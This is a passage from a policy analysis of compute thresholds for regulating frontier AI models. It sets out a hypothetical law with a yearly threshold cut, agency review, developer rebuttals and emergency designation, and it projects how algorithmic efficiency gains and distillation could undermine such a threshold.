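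Brundage and colleagues designed the recency criterion for a programme that sends auditors to the leading companies, and it suits that purpose. Its main problem in a law on catastrophic harm is that danger does not end after 12 months, so it is poorly suited to a permanent safety duty.

*Legal Considerations* discusses a related idea, which is to base coverage on how well regulators understand a model instead of on its age. The US Toxic Substances Control Act restricts any chemical that is not on an official list of substances already made in the country. A similar law for AI would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering each one when regulators understood its risks. That is a better reason to stop covering a model than its age, but officials would have to judge when they understood it well enough. Models they understood to be dangerous would then need a different law.

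### A worked combination

The table sets out an imaginary law that combines the more useful parts of these systems. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find general-purpose models that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage, even if newer models are stronger | American bills and laws on catastrophic risk |
| Initial number | 10^26 training operations from 1 January 2027 | SB 53 |
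| Default formula | Divide the number by 3 every 1 January | Merger notices |
| Review | The agency publishes a decision and its reasons every 1 October | SB 53 |
| Bounds | The agency may replace the default with any number from a fifth to five times the current one | FRONTIER Act, but in both directions |
| Rebuttal | A developer may show that its model is weaker than a reference model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2027 | EU AI Act |
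| Emergency designation | A written finding can bring a model under the law whatever its compute | FRONTIER Act, but without a compute threshold |

Crossing the threshold leads to notification, basic security and official tests, whose results determine any further duties. The agency has 90 days to decide a rebuttal. If it misses that deadline, only the notification duty continues until it decides.

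The default lowers the threshold because the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger. It also changes who benefits from delay. Inaction brings more models under the law, so companies that want a higher threshold have to give the agency evidence before October. If a court strikes down the agency's figure, the default applies instead. The default would also make the law harder to pass, because legislators would be voting to expand its coverage automatically.

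For emergencies, the imaginary law uses the time limits that the Office of Rep. Trahan describes in the FRONTIER Act. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government needs a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the government has to justify the order. The FRONTIER Act uses these orders to restrict models already above its threshold, while an order under the imaginary law could first bring a smaller model into scope.

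### Two years of assumed growth

The next table compares the threshold with the compute needed to match a January 2027 model trained with 10^26 operations, under three rates of efficiency improvement. The third column is for the case where the agency makes the largest permitted cut each year.

| Date | Default number | Lowest number the agency may set | Compute needed at 3× a year | At 6× | At 10× |
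|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 January 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 January 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

If improvement is threefold a year, the default threshold is exactly right on each reset date. By the day before the next reset it is three times too high, so a developer could finish a model in December that is as capable as the covered models without being covered. Monthly cuts of about 9% would nearly close that gap. To keep the rule predictable, each developer could use the threshold in force when it starts training.

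At sixfold improvement a year, the agency cannot keep up even if it makes the largest cut both times. By January 2029, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would match the original reference model and remain below the threshold. At tenfold improvement, the lowest threshold the agency is permitted to set would be four times too high. The agency might not set it that low anyway, because estimates of the yearly gain are so uncertain.

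Slower algorithmic progress would produce the opposite error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, matching the reference model in January 2029 would take 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The default of 1.1 × 10^25 would then cover some weaker models, whose developers would have to use the rebuttal route.

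Many developers could take that route. Interpolating between Epoch AI's median projections for 2028 and 2030 gives about 140 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2029, and the default would be nine times lower by then. If developers contested 100 classifications in a year, and each took two officials three weeks, the agency would need about 14 full-time staff for rebuttals alone. It could save work by exempting all models below a certain test score in one decision. But the reference model and the tests would have to remain usable, and METR's experience with withdrawn models shows that they might not.

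The agency could also reduce its workload by raising the threshold. If it used its full power twice, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10^27 by January 2029. A model trained with twenty times the compute of the original threshold would then be exempt, probably against the law's purpose, and the exempted companies would have no reason to sue. A safer version of the law would let the agency lower the threshold fivefold but raise it only twofold without a legislative vote.

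None of these adjustments helps when compute is the wrong measure. A model distilled from a 10^26-operation teacher using 3% of the teacher's compute would take 3 × 10^24 operations, below even the lowest threshold the agency could set for January 2029. A model that gained its abilities by using more compute when it runs could also stay below the threshold. The statute would need to explicitly authorise the agency to add a capability test, probably through a longer procedure than the one for changing the number.

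The imaginary law also leaves out specialised models, because its purpose covers only general-purpose ones. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the law could add a similar one. That threshold would need its own formula, since progress in biological models may not follow progress in language models.

Emergency designation can cover a distilled model, but only after someone has noticed the model. That may be too late if the developer has already published the weights.
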